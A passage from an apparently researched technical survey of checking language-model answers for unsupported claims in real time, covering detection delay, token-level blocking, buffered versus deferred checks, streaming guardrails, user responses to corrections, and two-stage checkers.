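| Recurrent network, which carries information forward | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A delay of 11 to 13 tokens lasts only about 0.2 seconds at 60 tokens a second, but the model writes eight to ten words in that time. The average unsupported passage is about 11 tokens long, so the alarm usually comes as the passage is ending. The two fastest detectors also caught less than a third of the errors. When Itkin counted the delay for a missed error as running to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens, or about three sentences of the contract answer.

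One false alarm per 100 correct tokens would be hard to tolerate, because it means about three in a 300-token answer. If false alarms came at random, only about 5% of fully correct answers of that length would have none. They also explain some of the missed errors, because Itkin counted an error as missed if an alarm came before it. When Itkin halved the permitted false alarm rate to one in 200 tokens, the CUSUM version's recall rose from 24% to 32%, while its delay grew to 13.3 tokens.

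A product would need a far lower false alarm rate than that. Allowing one false alarm in every 100 answers of 300 tokens means setting γ to 30,000. The theoretical limit depends on the logarithm of γ, so it would rise only to 2.9 tokens, but Itkin did not test real detectors near this setting.

Most of the gap between the theoretical and actual delay comes from the detector's score, which captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence available per token. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The rest of the delay arises because neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so each adds less new evidence than the formula assumes. Rescaling the scores can't help, and adding information from five resampled answers made no measurable difference.

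Itkin measured text statistics, entailment scores and token probabilities, not activations, so a probe might react sooner. Obeso and colleagues didn't measure delay, but they scored each entity using only its own tokens. Any entity their probe caught was therefore flagged before it ended, and half the entities in one test set were no longer than five tokens. The two studies aren't directly comparable because Obeso and colleagues counted false alarms only on labelled entities, whereas Itkin counted them on every token of ordinary text.

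Long reasoning needs a somewhat different approach because an early mistake can affect every later step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines the judgments of individual steps into a running signal for the reasoning so far.

### Blocking a word before the model chooses it

Even a fast alarm comes after the false words have begun, so a user may see them unless the product holds text back (the subject of the next section). Another possibility is to intervene before the model chooses a token. Beccard (2026), in *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system for this called LettucePrevent. It adds a step to the writing of each token:

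1. The system takes the most probable candidates for the next token.
2. A detector compares each candidate, together with the answer so far, with the source.
3. The system sharply lowers the score of any candidate that the detector rejects.
4. The model chooses its next token using the adjusted scores.

To save time, the system can skip the detector whenever the model's top candidate already has a high enough probability.

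Beccard tried two detectors. One is a rule that rejects any number missing from the source. The other is a 68-million-parameter model trained to find any kind of unsupported statement. This model reads only from left to right and can judge unfinished text, whereas an encoder checker expects a complete answer. Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* (2026), an article on the company's model-sharing site, gives the results for three open models writing summaries.

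| Model | Unsupported numbers in digits, without and with the number rule | Extra time | Unsupported passages, without and with the trained detector | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 → 23 (−66%) | 5% | 1,808 → 1,741 (not significant) | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 → 22 (−86%) | 9% | 2,232 → 2,269 (not significant) | 144% |
| Llama-2 7B | 71 → 25 (−65%) | 6% | 2,837 → 2,082 (−27%) | 742% |

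The number rule adds little delay. If the percentage slowdown were similar on the contract answer, which takes 5 seconds to write, the rule would add between a quarter and half a second. The improvement is smaller when numbers written as words are counted, because a model that can't write "30" may write "thirty" instead. With those numbers included, the overall reduction was 52% to 65%.

The test also counted numbers missing from the source, which are exactly what the rule forbids, so it doesn't show that the model chose the right number instead. Hugging Face gives an example source with revenue of 2,400 million in 2021 and 3,100 million in 2022. The rule would stop a model from giving the 2022 figure as 2,900 million but not as 2,400 million. It would also block correctly calculated figures, such as the percentage growth between the two years. The rule therefore suits only answers that copy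 figures from a source.

The trained detector is not ready for use in a live product. It made a significant difference only to Llama-2, which took more than eight times as long with the detector running. The average summary took 72 seconds longer, and the slowest took 251 seconds. The detector is weak, with an F1 of 39% on unfinished text. When it wrongly rejects a candidate, it steers the model away from a word that the source supports. The error counts are also uncertain, because they come from LettuceDetect and not from people. LettuceDetect found more unsupported passages in Llama-2's summaries than in Mistral's, the reverse of the order in RAGTruth's human labels.

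Hugging Face suggests that the detector helped only Llama-2 because the other two models split words into tokens differently from the detector's training data. That may be right, but the settings also differed. The detector ran at every token with Llama-2, but with Mistral the system skipped it whenever the top candidate had a probability above 80%, so it never examined Mistral's high-confidence errors.

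## Should the answer be shown before the check is finished?

In typed chat, a product with a fast checker can reasonably hold each sentence until it has been checked. If the check takes half a second, the first text appears less than a second late. If an LLM judge takes 7 seconds, the product must either keep the user waiting or show text that it may have to correct. Corrections are only partly effective, and they can't undo a payment that an agent has already sent.

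### Four ways to order writing, checking and display

1. The model writes the whole answer, the checker reads it once, and then the answer appears.
2. The model stops after each sentence and continues only when the checker has cleared it.
3. Each finished sentence waits in a buffer. The checker reads it while the model writes the next one, and the system releases it once it is cleared.
4. The text appears as the model writes it, and the verdict comes later.

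The first two are blocking checks, the third is a buffered check and the fourth is a deferred check.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give formulas for the first three. Their system screens answers for harmful content and not for hallucinations, but the timing works the same way for any checker. Suppose an answer has *N* tokens in *M* chunks, the model writes *v* tokens a second, and each check takes *D* seconds. Counting from the moment the model starts writing, the last chunk is cleared after:

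- one final check: *N*/*v* + *D*
- stopping after every chunk: *N*/*v* + *M* × *D*
- buffering: *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × Δ + *D*, where Δ = max(0, *D* − (*N*/*M*)/*v*)

Δ is the time each check keeps running after the model has finished the next chunk. The last check always adds its full time, because the model has nothing left to write while that check runs.

The contract answer takes 5 seconds to write, or 0.36 seconds for each of its 14 sentences. The table uses three checking times from earlier sections: 76 milliseconds (HaluGate), 500 milliseconds (the limit Google designed its service to meet) and 7 seconds (OpenAI's judge with its fastest models). Each cell gives the time until the first text appears, then the time until the whole answer is checked.

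| Arrangement | 76 ms check | 500 ms check | 7 s check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final check | 5.1 s, 5.1 s | 5.5 s, 5.5 s | 12 s, 12 s |
| Stop after every sentence | 0.4 s, 6.1 s | 0.9 s, 12 s | 7.4 s, 103 s |
| Buffer one sentence | 0.4 s, 5.1 s | 0.9 s, 7.4 s | 7.4 s, 98 s |
| Show at once, one check at the end | 0 s, 5.1 s | 0 s, 5.5 s | 0 s, 12 s |

These times exclude the time to fetch the source and the time to first token. They also assume that checking one sentence takes as long as checking the whole answer, which is roughly right when most of the checker's work is reading the source.

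If each check takes 500 milliseconds, buffering finishes about two seconds later than checking the whole answer once at the end, but the user starts reading more than four seconds sooner. The later finish hardly matters to someone who reads from the top, because the buffer releases a sentence of about 16 words every half second, or roughly 1,900 words a minute, which is much faster than people read.

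Stopping after every sentence is never faster than buffering. Its one advantage is that the system can correct a sentence before the model builds on it. If the model gets the notice period wrong and then calculates a leaving date from it, a buffered system may have to discard both sentences.

In simulations by Yu, Wang and colleagues, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total, while buffering, which lets the model keep writing during checks, added only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished each chunk before the previous check was done, and the added delay rose to about 100 milliseconds. The simulations replayed finished answers and used the average time for every check, so they don't show how unusually slow checks would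 affect the delay.

### When does a buffer hide the check?

A buffer hides the check only if Δ is zero, which requires

*D* ≤ (*N*/*M*)/*v*

In words, the check must take no longer than the model needs to write one chunk. For the contract answer, the limit is 0.36 seconds. If the check takes longer, the buffering formula simplifies to (*N*/*M*)/*v* + *M* × *D*. The checks then run back to back, so a model that writes faster would barely shorten the wait.

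Checking larger chunks is the least demanding remedy. A chunk has to contain at least *D* × *v* tokens, which is 30 for a half-second check at 60 tokens a second. Checking two sentences at a time meets this minimum. The first text then appears after 1.2 seconds, the whole answer is checked after 5.5 seconds, and the system makes seven checks instead of 14. But the first chunk takes at least *D* seconds to write and another *D* to check, so the system can't show anything before 2*D* if the checks are to be fully hidden. For a 7-second check that is 14 seconds, longer than the wait when the whole answer is checked once.

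Running several checks at the same time also relaxes the rule. With *k* simultaneous checks, the system can clear a chunk every *D*/*k* seconds on average, so *k* must be at least *D* divided by the time it takes to write one chunk. Two simultaneous checks are enough for the half-second checker. They reduce the completion time from 7.4 to 5.5 seconds, and the first sentence still appears after 0.9 seconds. The 7-second judge would need all 14 checks to overlap, and the first sentence would then appear after 7.4 seconds and the last after 12.

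Overlapping checks need more hardware at any one moment, but the number of checks stays the same. Checking the answer in pieces adds a larger burden because each check rereads the source. With a 4,000-token source, 14 separate checks read about 56,000 tokens of source text, while one final check reads 4,000. If each check also rereads the answer so far, the total amount of answer text read grows with the square of the answer's length. In this example, the checks read 105 sentences in total instead of 14.

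Making 14 checks instead of one also raises the chance that at least one is slow. Readers may not notice a slow check late in the answer because they haven't read that far, but a slow check on the first sentence leaves the screen empty.

With a very fast model, it makes sense to wait for the whole answer and check it once. Celeris-1 generates 1,663 tokens a second, or a sentence every 13 milliseconds, so even a 76-millisecond check takes longer than writing the next sentence. Buffering and checking each sentence would take 1.1 seconds in total, while generating the whole answer and checking it at the end would take 0.26 seconds.

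### Chunk size and lookback

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks to language models, splits the text by token count, regardless of sentence boundaries. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default chunk is 200 tokens. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so a sentence that crosses the boundary can be judged as a whole. For the contract answer, the first check would cover tokens 1 to 200 and the second tokens 151 to 300.

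NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for detecting hallucinations. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but a checker is more likely to miss problems that span two chunks. A 200-token chunk of the contract answer takes 3.3 seconds to write, so with a half-second check, nothing appears for 3.8 seconds if the system holds the text until the check is finished.

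By default, though, the toolkit shows users each chunk before checking it. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the bad text stays on the screen. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, for 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with the default streaming settings and after 3.68 seconds without streaming. The time saved comes from showing unchecked text, so the 0.55 seconds doesn't measure the delay when text is checked before it is shown.

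Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made the opposite choice. By default, its service holds each chunk until the scan is complete, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The default chunk interval is 50 characters, or about eight words, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), which is often too short to contain a complete claim.

Even a 50-token lookback covers only a little more than two sentences of the contract answer. If the first sentence establishes that the answer is about the monthly plan and the twelfth gives the fee "for this plan", a checker without access to the first sentence can't identify which fee to look up.

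### Errors that appear only later

Some verdicts change when more text arrives. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studies this for filters that search for forbidden patterns. A filter searching for the word "cat" finds a match when the text so far ends in "cat", but loses it if the next letter makes the word "cats". Frost's filter tracks which matches are still provisional and decides before each chunk goes out, because a released chunk can't be recalled.

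The same problem is harder to solve for claims. The sentence "You can cancel with 60 days' notice" may match the contract. If the next sentence adds "This also applies during the first year" and the contract forbids that, the error depends on both sentences, and the user has already seen the first. A checker can also raise a false alarm by judging a sentence alone. For example, "You can cancel at any time" looks wrong until the next sentence gives the exception. A buffer that checks sentences one by one therefore gives less assurance than a check of the whole answer. A final check of the full text can find errors the earlier checks missed, but only as a deferred check.

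Checkers built for finished answers can also do badly on partial ones. WildGuard, a model that screens complete answers for harm, had an F1 of 95% on whole answers in the test set built by Yu, Wang and colleagues. When it received the same kind of answers one chunk at a time, it wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. SentGuard, which they trained on both whole and partial answers, wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers on average across five test sets. An encoder checker such as LettuceDetect, which expects a complete answer, may not keep its published accuracy when it checks partial answers in a buffer.

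The way the system splits the text also affects the check. SentGuard ends a "sentence" at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, including commas and decimal points inside numbers. This may do little harm when the system is looking for dangerous instructions, but a fact-checker that split text this way would check "The fee is 1,500 euros" as "The fee is 1," and then "500 euros", both of which give the wrong number.

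### Do people believe the correction?

Whether a deferred check comes too late depends on how fast the user reads. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about 12 seconds to finish the first three sentences of the contract answer. If the wrong notice period is in the third sentence, a checker that takes half a second per sentence flags it within 2 seconds, well before most people reach it. A judge that takes 7 seconds and starts only when the answer is complete returns its result after 12 seconds, just as the user reads the wrong number.

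Psychologists have studied how people respond to corrections since long before chatbots. In the usual experiment, which *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes, people read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one corrects it. People keep using the false cause in their reasoning even when they remember the correction, which researchers call the continued-influence effect. However, *Did he or didn't he?* notes that studies of impressions of other people have found the effect only some of the time.

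Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested corrections on text from ChatGPT. Across two experiments, 1,223 Americans read either a neutral article or a misleading one in favour of trickle-down economics, then rated related statements. Some saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer made no detectable difference to how much the article swayed them. A 77-word correction, which told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, modestly reduced the article's influence (by 0.36 standard deviations), but these readers were still more persuaded than people who had never seen the misleading article. Only readers who received both a warning about AI before the article and the correction after it were statistically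 indistinguishable from that group.

A wrong notice period should be easier to correct than an economic argument, because the right number replaces it. Spearing and colleagues also used a general correction that did not rebut each false argument. They cite a meta-analysis in which corrections had a much larger average effect than theirs, 0.82 standard deviations. Their results are better evidence against the standing disclaimer than against a specific correction.

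A correction can work better when it repeats the claim it replaces. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading news stories in which a later passage sometimes replaced the stated cause of an event. Corrections took extra effort to read, but when they repeated the original claim, people read faster and remembered the event better. Earlier experiments had found that such reminders also reduce reliance on the false claim. This is a reason to add a note such as "The notice period is 60 days, not 30 as stated above", so that readers know which belief to change, rather than silently replace the number. Explaining how the mistake came about seems less useful. In two experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, found no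 evidence that corrections worked better when they gave the reason for the error.

### Who should make the correction?

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the correction came from Drew, from a second chatbot presented as an expert, or from a web page. Belief in the false statement fell by about the same amount in all three groups, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. People rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself, and 4.8 when the correction came from either of the other sources.

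Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction doesn't damage credibility, but every participant saw an error, so the experiment can't show how much trust there would have been without one. Drew also talked people through the evidence and asked for their reasoning, which is much more than a one-line notice does. The result still suggests presenting a correction as part of the assistant's own reply rather than as a banner from a separate "fact-checker".

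A product can't rely on the model to correct its own wrong answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models can take back a wrong answer without being asked, but rarely do. The checker has to find the error and pass it to the model, which can then write the correction.

### Speech and actions

A chat window can strike out a wrong sentence and show the right one next to it, but a voice system has to speak the correction later, when the caller may already be writing down the wrong date or have hung up.

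Speech gives the checker more time. At about 150 words a minute, the contract answer takes 90 seconds to say, and each sentence lasts more than 6 seconds. A cascade produces the text before the audio, so it can check each later sentence while an earlier one is playing. Only the first sentence has to wait. With a half-second check, it is ready after 0.9 seconds, which just about fits the time a voice call leaves for checking. An opening sentence that makes no claim, such as "Let me look at the termination clause", needs no check and gives the checker another few seconds. Models that produce audio directly are harder to check because, as Yu, Wang and colleagues point out, sound has no explicit sentence boundaries at which to cut.

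Actions need to be checked before they run, because a correction on the screen doesn't reverse a payment or a cancellation. Akka's *Streaming and flow control*, a guide from a company that sells agent-building software, describes a system that holds back the agent's tool calls even while its text is streaming. The check can be narrow because a payment has only a few fields, such as an amount and an account, which simple rules can compare with the source in microseconds.

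The developer also has to decide what happens if the check fails to run properly. Akka treats an error or a timeout in a required check as a refusal and stops the output. According to its guide, a system that let text through in such cases would stop checking when it was under heavy load. Stopping the output is the right default for actions. In ordinary chat, withholding an answer because the checker was slow may do more harm than showing it marked as unchecked.

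### What should happen to a flagged claim?

According to vLLM, developers can set HaluGate to respond to a flagged answer by attaching a warning for the application to read, inserting a warning into the answer, blocking the answer, or only recording the flag. The first option puts the verdict in the response's HTTP headers, which are normally sent before the text, so the check has to finish before the answer goes out. Rewriting the answer is another option.

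| Response | Extra wait after the check | If the flag is wrong | If the text is already on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None | The user notices nothing | Still possible |
| Warn | None | The user doubts a correct claim | Still possible, as a late notice |
| Rewrite | About 1.4–2.9 s for one sentence | A correct claim may become wrong | Only as a visible correction |
| Withhold | None | The user loses a correct answer | Too late for what has appeared |

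If the model takes 0.55 to 2.04 seconds to start rewriting, 0.36 seconds to write the new sentence and half a second to check it again, the total wait for the contract answer is roughly 8.5 to 11.4 seconds. This includes fetching the source, starting the first draft and running a final check. The total is close to the limit for typed chat, but only flagged answers take this long.

When the answer is shown limits how a system can respond to a failed check. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for a family of Polish language models. If the user receives the answer in one piece, the guard has the model revise the offending passage and checks it again before delivery. If the answer is streaming, the guard holds one sentence at a time, and at the first violation it ends the stream and substitutes a refusal. That suits dangerous instructions, where the rest of the answer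 is likely to be just as bad, but in the contract answer it would discard correct claims because of one wrong number.

False alarms also do the most harm when the product withholds flagged answers, because the user can lose a whole answer over one wrongly flagged claim. A product could block only answers that directly contradict the source and attach a warning to claims the source doesn't mention.

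A warning that highlights one phrase may lead readers to assume that the system has verified everything else, as *SpanUQ* (2026) cautions. With a checker like LettuceDetect, which finds 54% of unsupported passages, nearly half of the errors would appear in text that looks approved. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because nobody could tell which of two equally confident answers was wrong. It also cites a study in which showing sources made people rely less on incorrect answers. For the contract, a link to the termination clause is probably more useful than a label reading "82% confident".

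Some products let the application decide what to do when an answer fails the check. Portkey, a service that passes requests on to language models, streams the answer normally and sends the verdict in one extra message at the end. Portkey suggests that the application then retry, switch to another model, filter the answer or show a warning. Unless developers change a compatibility setting, the check runs but the application never receives the verdict.

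Logging flags without acting on them is a sensible way to start, because a checker's published precision rarely carries over to a new product. It doesn't protect the users who see the flagged answers. But if people review 200 randomly chosen flags, they can estimate precision to within about 7 percentage points before the system blocks anything. To find out what the checker misses, they also have to read answers it did not flag.

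## Which answers are worth checking?

A product can cut the cost of checking by skipping requests that need no facts, checking only the riskiest claims in an answer, or running a cheap checker on everything and passing the doubtful cases to a better one. These methods help less with the longest waits, and they can miss errors in whatever they skip.

### Skipping requests that need no facts

HaluGate starts with a filter that reads the user's request and predicts whether the answer will need fact-checking. The filter sends "When was Einstein born?" on to the detector, but not a request for a poem about autumn or help with Python code. This prevents false alarms, such as a warning that a poem contains unsupported claims. vLLM trained the filter, a small encoder, on 50,000 examples from 14 datasets. It takes about 12 milliseconds and was right on 96.4% of validation examples.

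According to vLLM, filtering gives a 72.2% efficiency gain when about 35% of requests need no facts. Skipping those requests can't produce a gain that large, because it cuts the detector's work by at most 35%, and running the filter uses up part of the saving. With 4,000 tokens of source text, the detector takes 125 milliseconds. Adding 12 milliseconds for the filter, the average falls to 12 + 0.65 × 125, or 93 milliseconds, a saving of 25%. With 16,000 tokens, it falls from 365 to 249 milliseconds, a saving of 32%. Measured as extra capacity, the gain is still at most 54%. The rest might come from counting requests without a tool result, which also skip the detector because there is no source to compare the answer with, but vLLM doesn't show the calculation.

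The 96.4% may not carry over to real traffic either. The training examples that need checking come mostly from question-answering datasets, while the rest come from collections of stories, code and opinions, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. Real requests mix the two kinds of task. For example, "Write a friendly letter ending this contract" looks like a writing task, but a wrong notice period in the letter could be costly. For finance, healthcare and law, the model card for vLLM's *HaluGate Sentinel* (2024) recommends conservative thresholds that send more requests to the checker.

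### Choosing claims by risk and by harm

Checking a few claims at random is likely to miss errors when they are rare. If a system checks five of the 23 claims in the contract answer, it has a 22% chance of including the one that is wrong. It would have to check 22 to have at least a 95% chance of including it. If five claims were wrong, five checks would have a 75% chance of including at least one. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a study of random audits, therefore recommends either checking more claims as answers get longer or limiting answer length.

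A better way to choose which claims to check is to first leave out those that need no evidence. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 79% at separating claims that need external evidence from those that don't. A probe or a small checker can then rank the remaining claims by how likely they are to be wrong.

A live system can also rank claims by potential harm. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that human fact-checkers can't check everything, so they often start with the most harmful claims. *VetScore* (2026), a method for grading answers to veterinary questions, has a language model rate each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm), and errors in higher-rated claims lower the score more. A live system could use the same ratings to decide what to check first.

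The rankings can disagree, as these invented figures for three claims about a contract show:

| Claim | Chance of error | Cost if wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed the contract | 10% | €10 | €1 |
| The notice period | 4% | €1,000 | €40 |
| The limit on liability | 0.1% | €20,000 | €20 |

If there is time for only one check, checking the notice period prevents the most expected damage, because it has the highest product of error probability and harm. The signature would come first if answers were ranked by probability alone, and the liability limit if they were ranked by harm alone. But the harm estimates need to be realistic. On a five-point scale, the worst error counts only five times as much as a trivial one, when the real difference may be a factor of thousands.

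A check also helps only if the checker can find the error and the system can fix it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested this in a pilot with 200 items, of which 20% could be reviewed. Ranking items by a language model's risk score alone left an exposure of 0.64 to wrong answers and 0.75 to repairable errors (lower is better). Multiplying the risk score by "affordance", roughly how readily a reviewer could act on the item, cut exposure to repairable errors to 0.64 and barely changed exposure to wrong answers. Adding an estimate of impact gave the lowest exposure to wrong answers and to severe ones, but raised exposure to repairable errors to 0.72. The best ranking therefore depends on which kind of error the product most needs to avoid.

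### Passing doubtful cases to a slower checker

In a two-stage system, a fast checker examines everything and passes a share *p* of cases to a slower one. If the stages take *D*₁ and *D*₂ seconds on average, the average delay is

*D*₁ + *p* × *D*₂

Using both checkers is faster on average than using the slow one every time only if *D*₁ is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*₂. A fast first checker easily meets this condition. If a 76-millisecond checker sends 10% of answers to a 7-second judge, the average delay is about 0.8 seconds, which seems short enough even for a voice call.

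But nine in ten users wait 0.08 seconds and the tenth waits more than 7, so no user experiences that average. Whenever *p* is above 5%, the 95th-percentile delay includes the slow check. At 10%, it is roughly the fast check plus the slow checker's median delay, and at 30%, it is the fast check plus the slow checker's 83rd-percentile delay. Microsoft's service sent only 3.2% of outputs to GPT-4, which is below the 5% threshold.

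The share of claims passed to the slow checker also has to be converted to a share of answers, as with slow verdicts. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being passed on, 69% of answers with 23 claims would have to wait for the slow checker.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a two-stage system on 495 human-labelled claims. The first stage was Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. The roughly 30% of claims on which Jev was unsure went to GPT-6 Astra.

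| System | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Two stages | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to be meaningful. The two-stage system cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra, but it accepted more unsupported claims, the error a checker is meant to prevent. Using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to pass on also helped little, since passing on a similar share at random gave 73.4% accuracy for $2.81. The two models were about equally accurate, so almost any mixture of them would be too. Jev's probabilities separated supported from unsupported claims fairly well (an AUC of 0.87), but its confidence was a weaker guide to its own mistakes (0.72), which is what a two-stage system relies on.

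Do Rosario and Atef also found that choosing the confidence threshold on the same claims used for scoring raised the apparent accuracy to 75.8%. A developer who tunes a threshold this way should expect worse results in use. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification, and they didn't measure delay.

*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports a better result with a first stage that needs even less computation, a statistical score that takes about 2.6 microseconds per token. On one test set, sending 10% of inputs to a detector that needs much more computation preserved most of the accuracy of sending them all. But the score is poor at catching reasoning errors, so answers with those errors will probably not be sent to the detector.

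### Errors the second stage never sees

Like HaluGate's explainer, any second stage can judge only what the first stage passes on, so errors that the first stage accepts are lost.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this loss on maths problems with known answers. A small model answered each problem, and a verifier that couldn't see the right answer decided whether to accept the small model's answer or pass the problem to a stronger model. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12% to 55% as the answering model grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. A first-stage checker may therefore miss a larger share of errors after the answering model is upgraded.

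A stronger verifier missed fewer wrong answers. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of them, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. But it also sent 46% of all answers to the stronger model when only 39% were wrong, which raised the cost of running the system.

When Rajput and colleagues retrained the answering model on the cases the verifier had rejected, the model got worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, but the gap is large, and the same problem can affect any two-stage system because errors that the verifier accepts count as correct in every figure derived from its verdicts.

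The remedy is to send some confidently accepted cases to the better checker as well. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, build this into a rule with two thresholds. Suppose the cheap checker gives a claim a probability *w* of being right, and these probabilities are accurate. Let a thorough check cost 1 unit, accepting a wrong claim *a* units and rejecting a right one *b* units. The expected costs are then:

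- accept: *a* × (1 − *w*)
- reject: *b* × *w*
- check thoroughly: 1

The system chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 5, it accepts claims with a probability above 0.95, rejects those below 0.2 and checks the rest. The threshold for accepting a claim rises with the harm a mistake would do. For a notice period, *a* might be 1,000, and the system would accept a claim without a thorough check only above 0.999.

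Real probabilities are rarely that accurate, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as results come in, using a small random sample of the confident cases. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the thorough checker could inspect each step, their method solved 43.1% of puzzles with an average of 2.87 thorough checks per puzzle. Checking every step thoroughly solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks, and the less thorough checker alone solved 33.6%. The method saved less on the hardest maths problems, where the less thorough checker's scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. Because the method limits the average error rate over all cases, it could still do badly on an uncommon type, such as questions about liability.

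Problems take longer to detect when fewer answers are checked. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), verifying a random tenth of 2,000 cases cut the number of checks to 199, but the system needed 705 cases instead of 70 before it could certify that its error rate was within the limit.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

A system can use the same idea to decide whether to look for a source at all. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which Llama 3.1 8B answers from memory, splits its answer into claims and scores its confidence in them. If the score is high enough, the system stops there. Otherwise it searches trusted sites for the subject, then the wider web, writes a new answer and checks each claim against the results. If no answer passes, it returns an apology.

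On general questions, the system skipped the search 20% of the time. A larger model compared the system's answers with plain answers from Llama, rating the system's better on 50% of these questions and many of the rest as ties. The system did best on questions about who held a position between two dates, winning 83.7% of comparisons. That figure covers only 86 of the 150 questions because the search quota ran out.

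These results show that searching helps a small model, but showing that it is safe to stop early would take a comparison with a version that always searches. Haque and colleagues don't report delays, and the first stage already needs several model calls, so skipping one search in five may not make the system faster on average. Searching also failed to catch some false assumptions in the questions. For example, when asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, the system found reports of his 2022 victory and wrongly confirmed a second win.

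### When errors are rare, most flags are wrong

As the contract example showed, precision falls when errors are rare. If a share *q* of claims is wrong, *R* is the checker's recall and *F* its false-positive rate, then

precision = *R* × *q* / (*R* × *q* + *F* × (1 − *q*))

Suppose a checker has 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, which is close to the best probe's performance. If 20% of claims are wrong, 64% of its flags will be correct, but that share falls to 12.5% if only 2% of claims are wrong. For half of its flags to be correct at the 2% error rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.4% with recall unchanged.

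Selective checking can help by concentrating the errors. If 35% of requests contain no factual claims and the system skips them, the error rate among the checked answers rises from 2% to 3.1%, and precision rises from 12.5% to 18%. A second checker with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged answers, would raise precision from 12.5% to 50% and cut recall to 49% if the two checkers made independent mistakes. Checkers' mistakes usually aren't independent, though. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as independence would predict.

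*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out the consequences for tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. An audit found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Kim and colleagues gave each tool a mix of genuine references and altered or invented ones, whose defects ranged from a non-existent venue to one changed word in a title. The tools checked only whether the details of a reference were right, not whether the cited paper supported the claim. The table assumes that 2% of references are bad. Costs are estimates from list prices, and times come from two sets of references, so small differences mean little.

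| Checker | Recall | False positives | Flags that are right | Median time | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 11.0 s | at least $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | 2.4 s | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% | 2.0 s | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% | 9.2 s | $5.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 7.4 s | $0.25 |

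Newer models have replaced most of these, but the arithmetic still applies. If 20 of 1,000 references were bad, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would each find about 18 of them. Opus would raise 169 flags and DeepSeek 706. DeepSeek costs $4.75 less, but at one minute per flag, a reviewer would spend about nine more hours checking its flags.

Letting GPT-5.1 search databases improved recall but did not solve this, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. In a separate test with simple title matching, flagging a reference when any of three databases lacked it gave 73% false positives. Flagging only references missing from all three cut false positives to 5%, but recall fell from 84% to 25%, because a reference with a real title and the wrong venue still matches.

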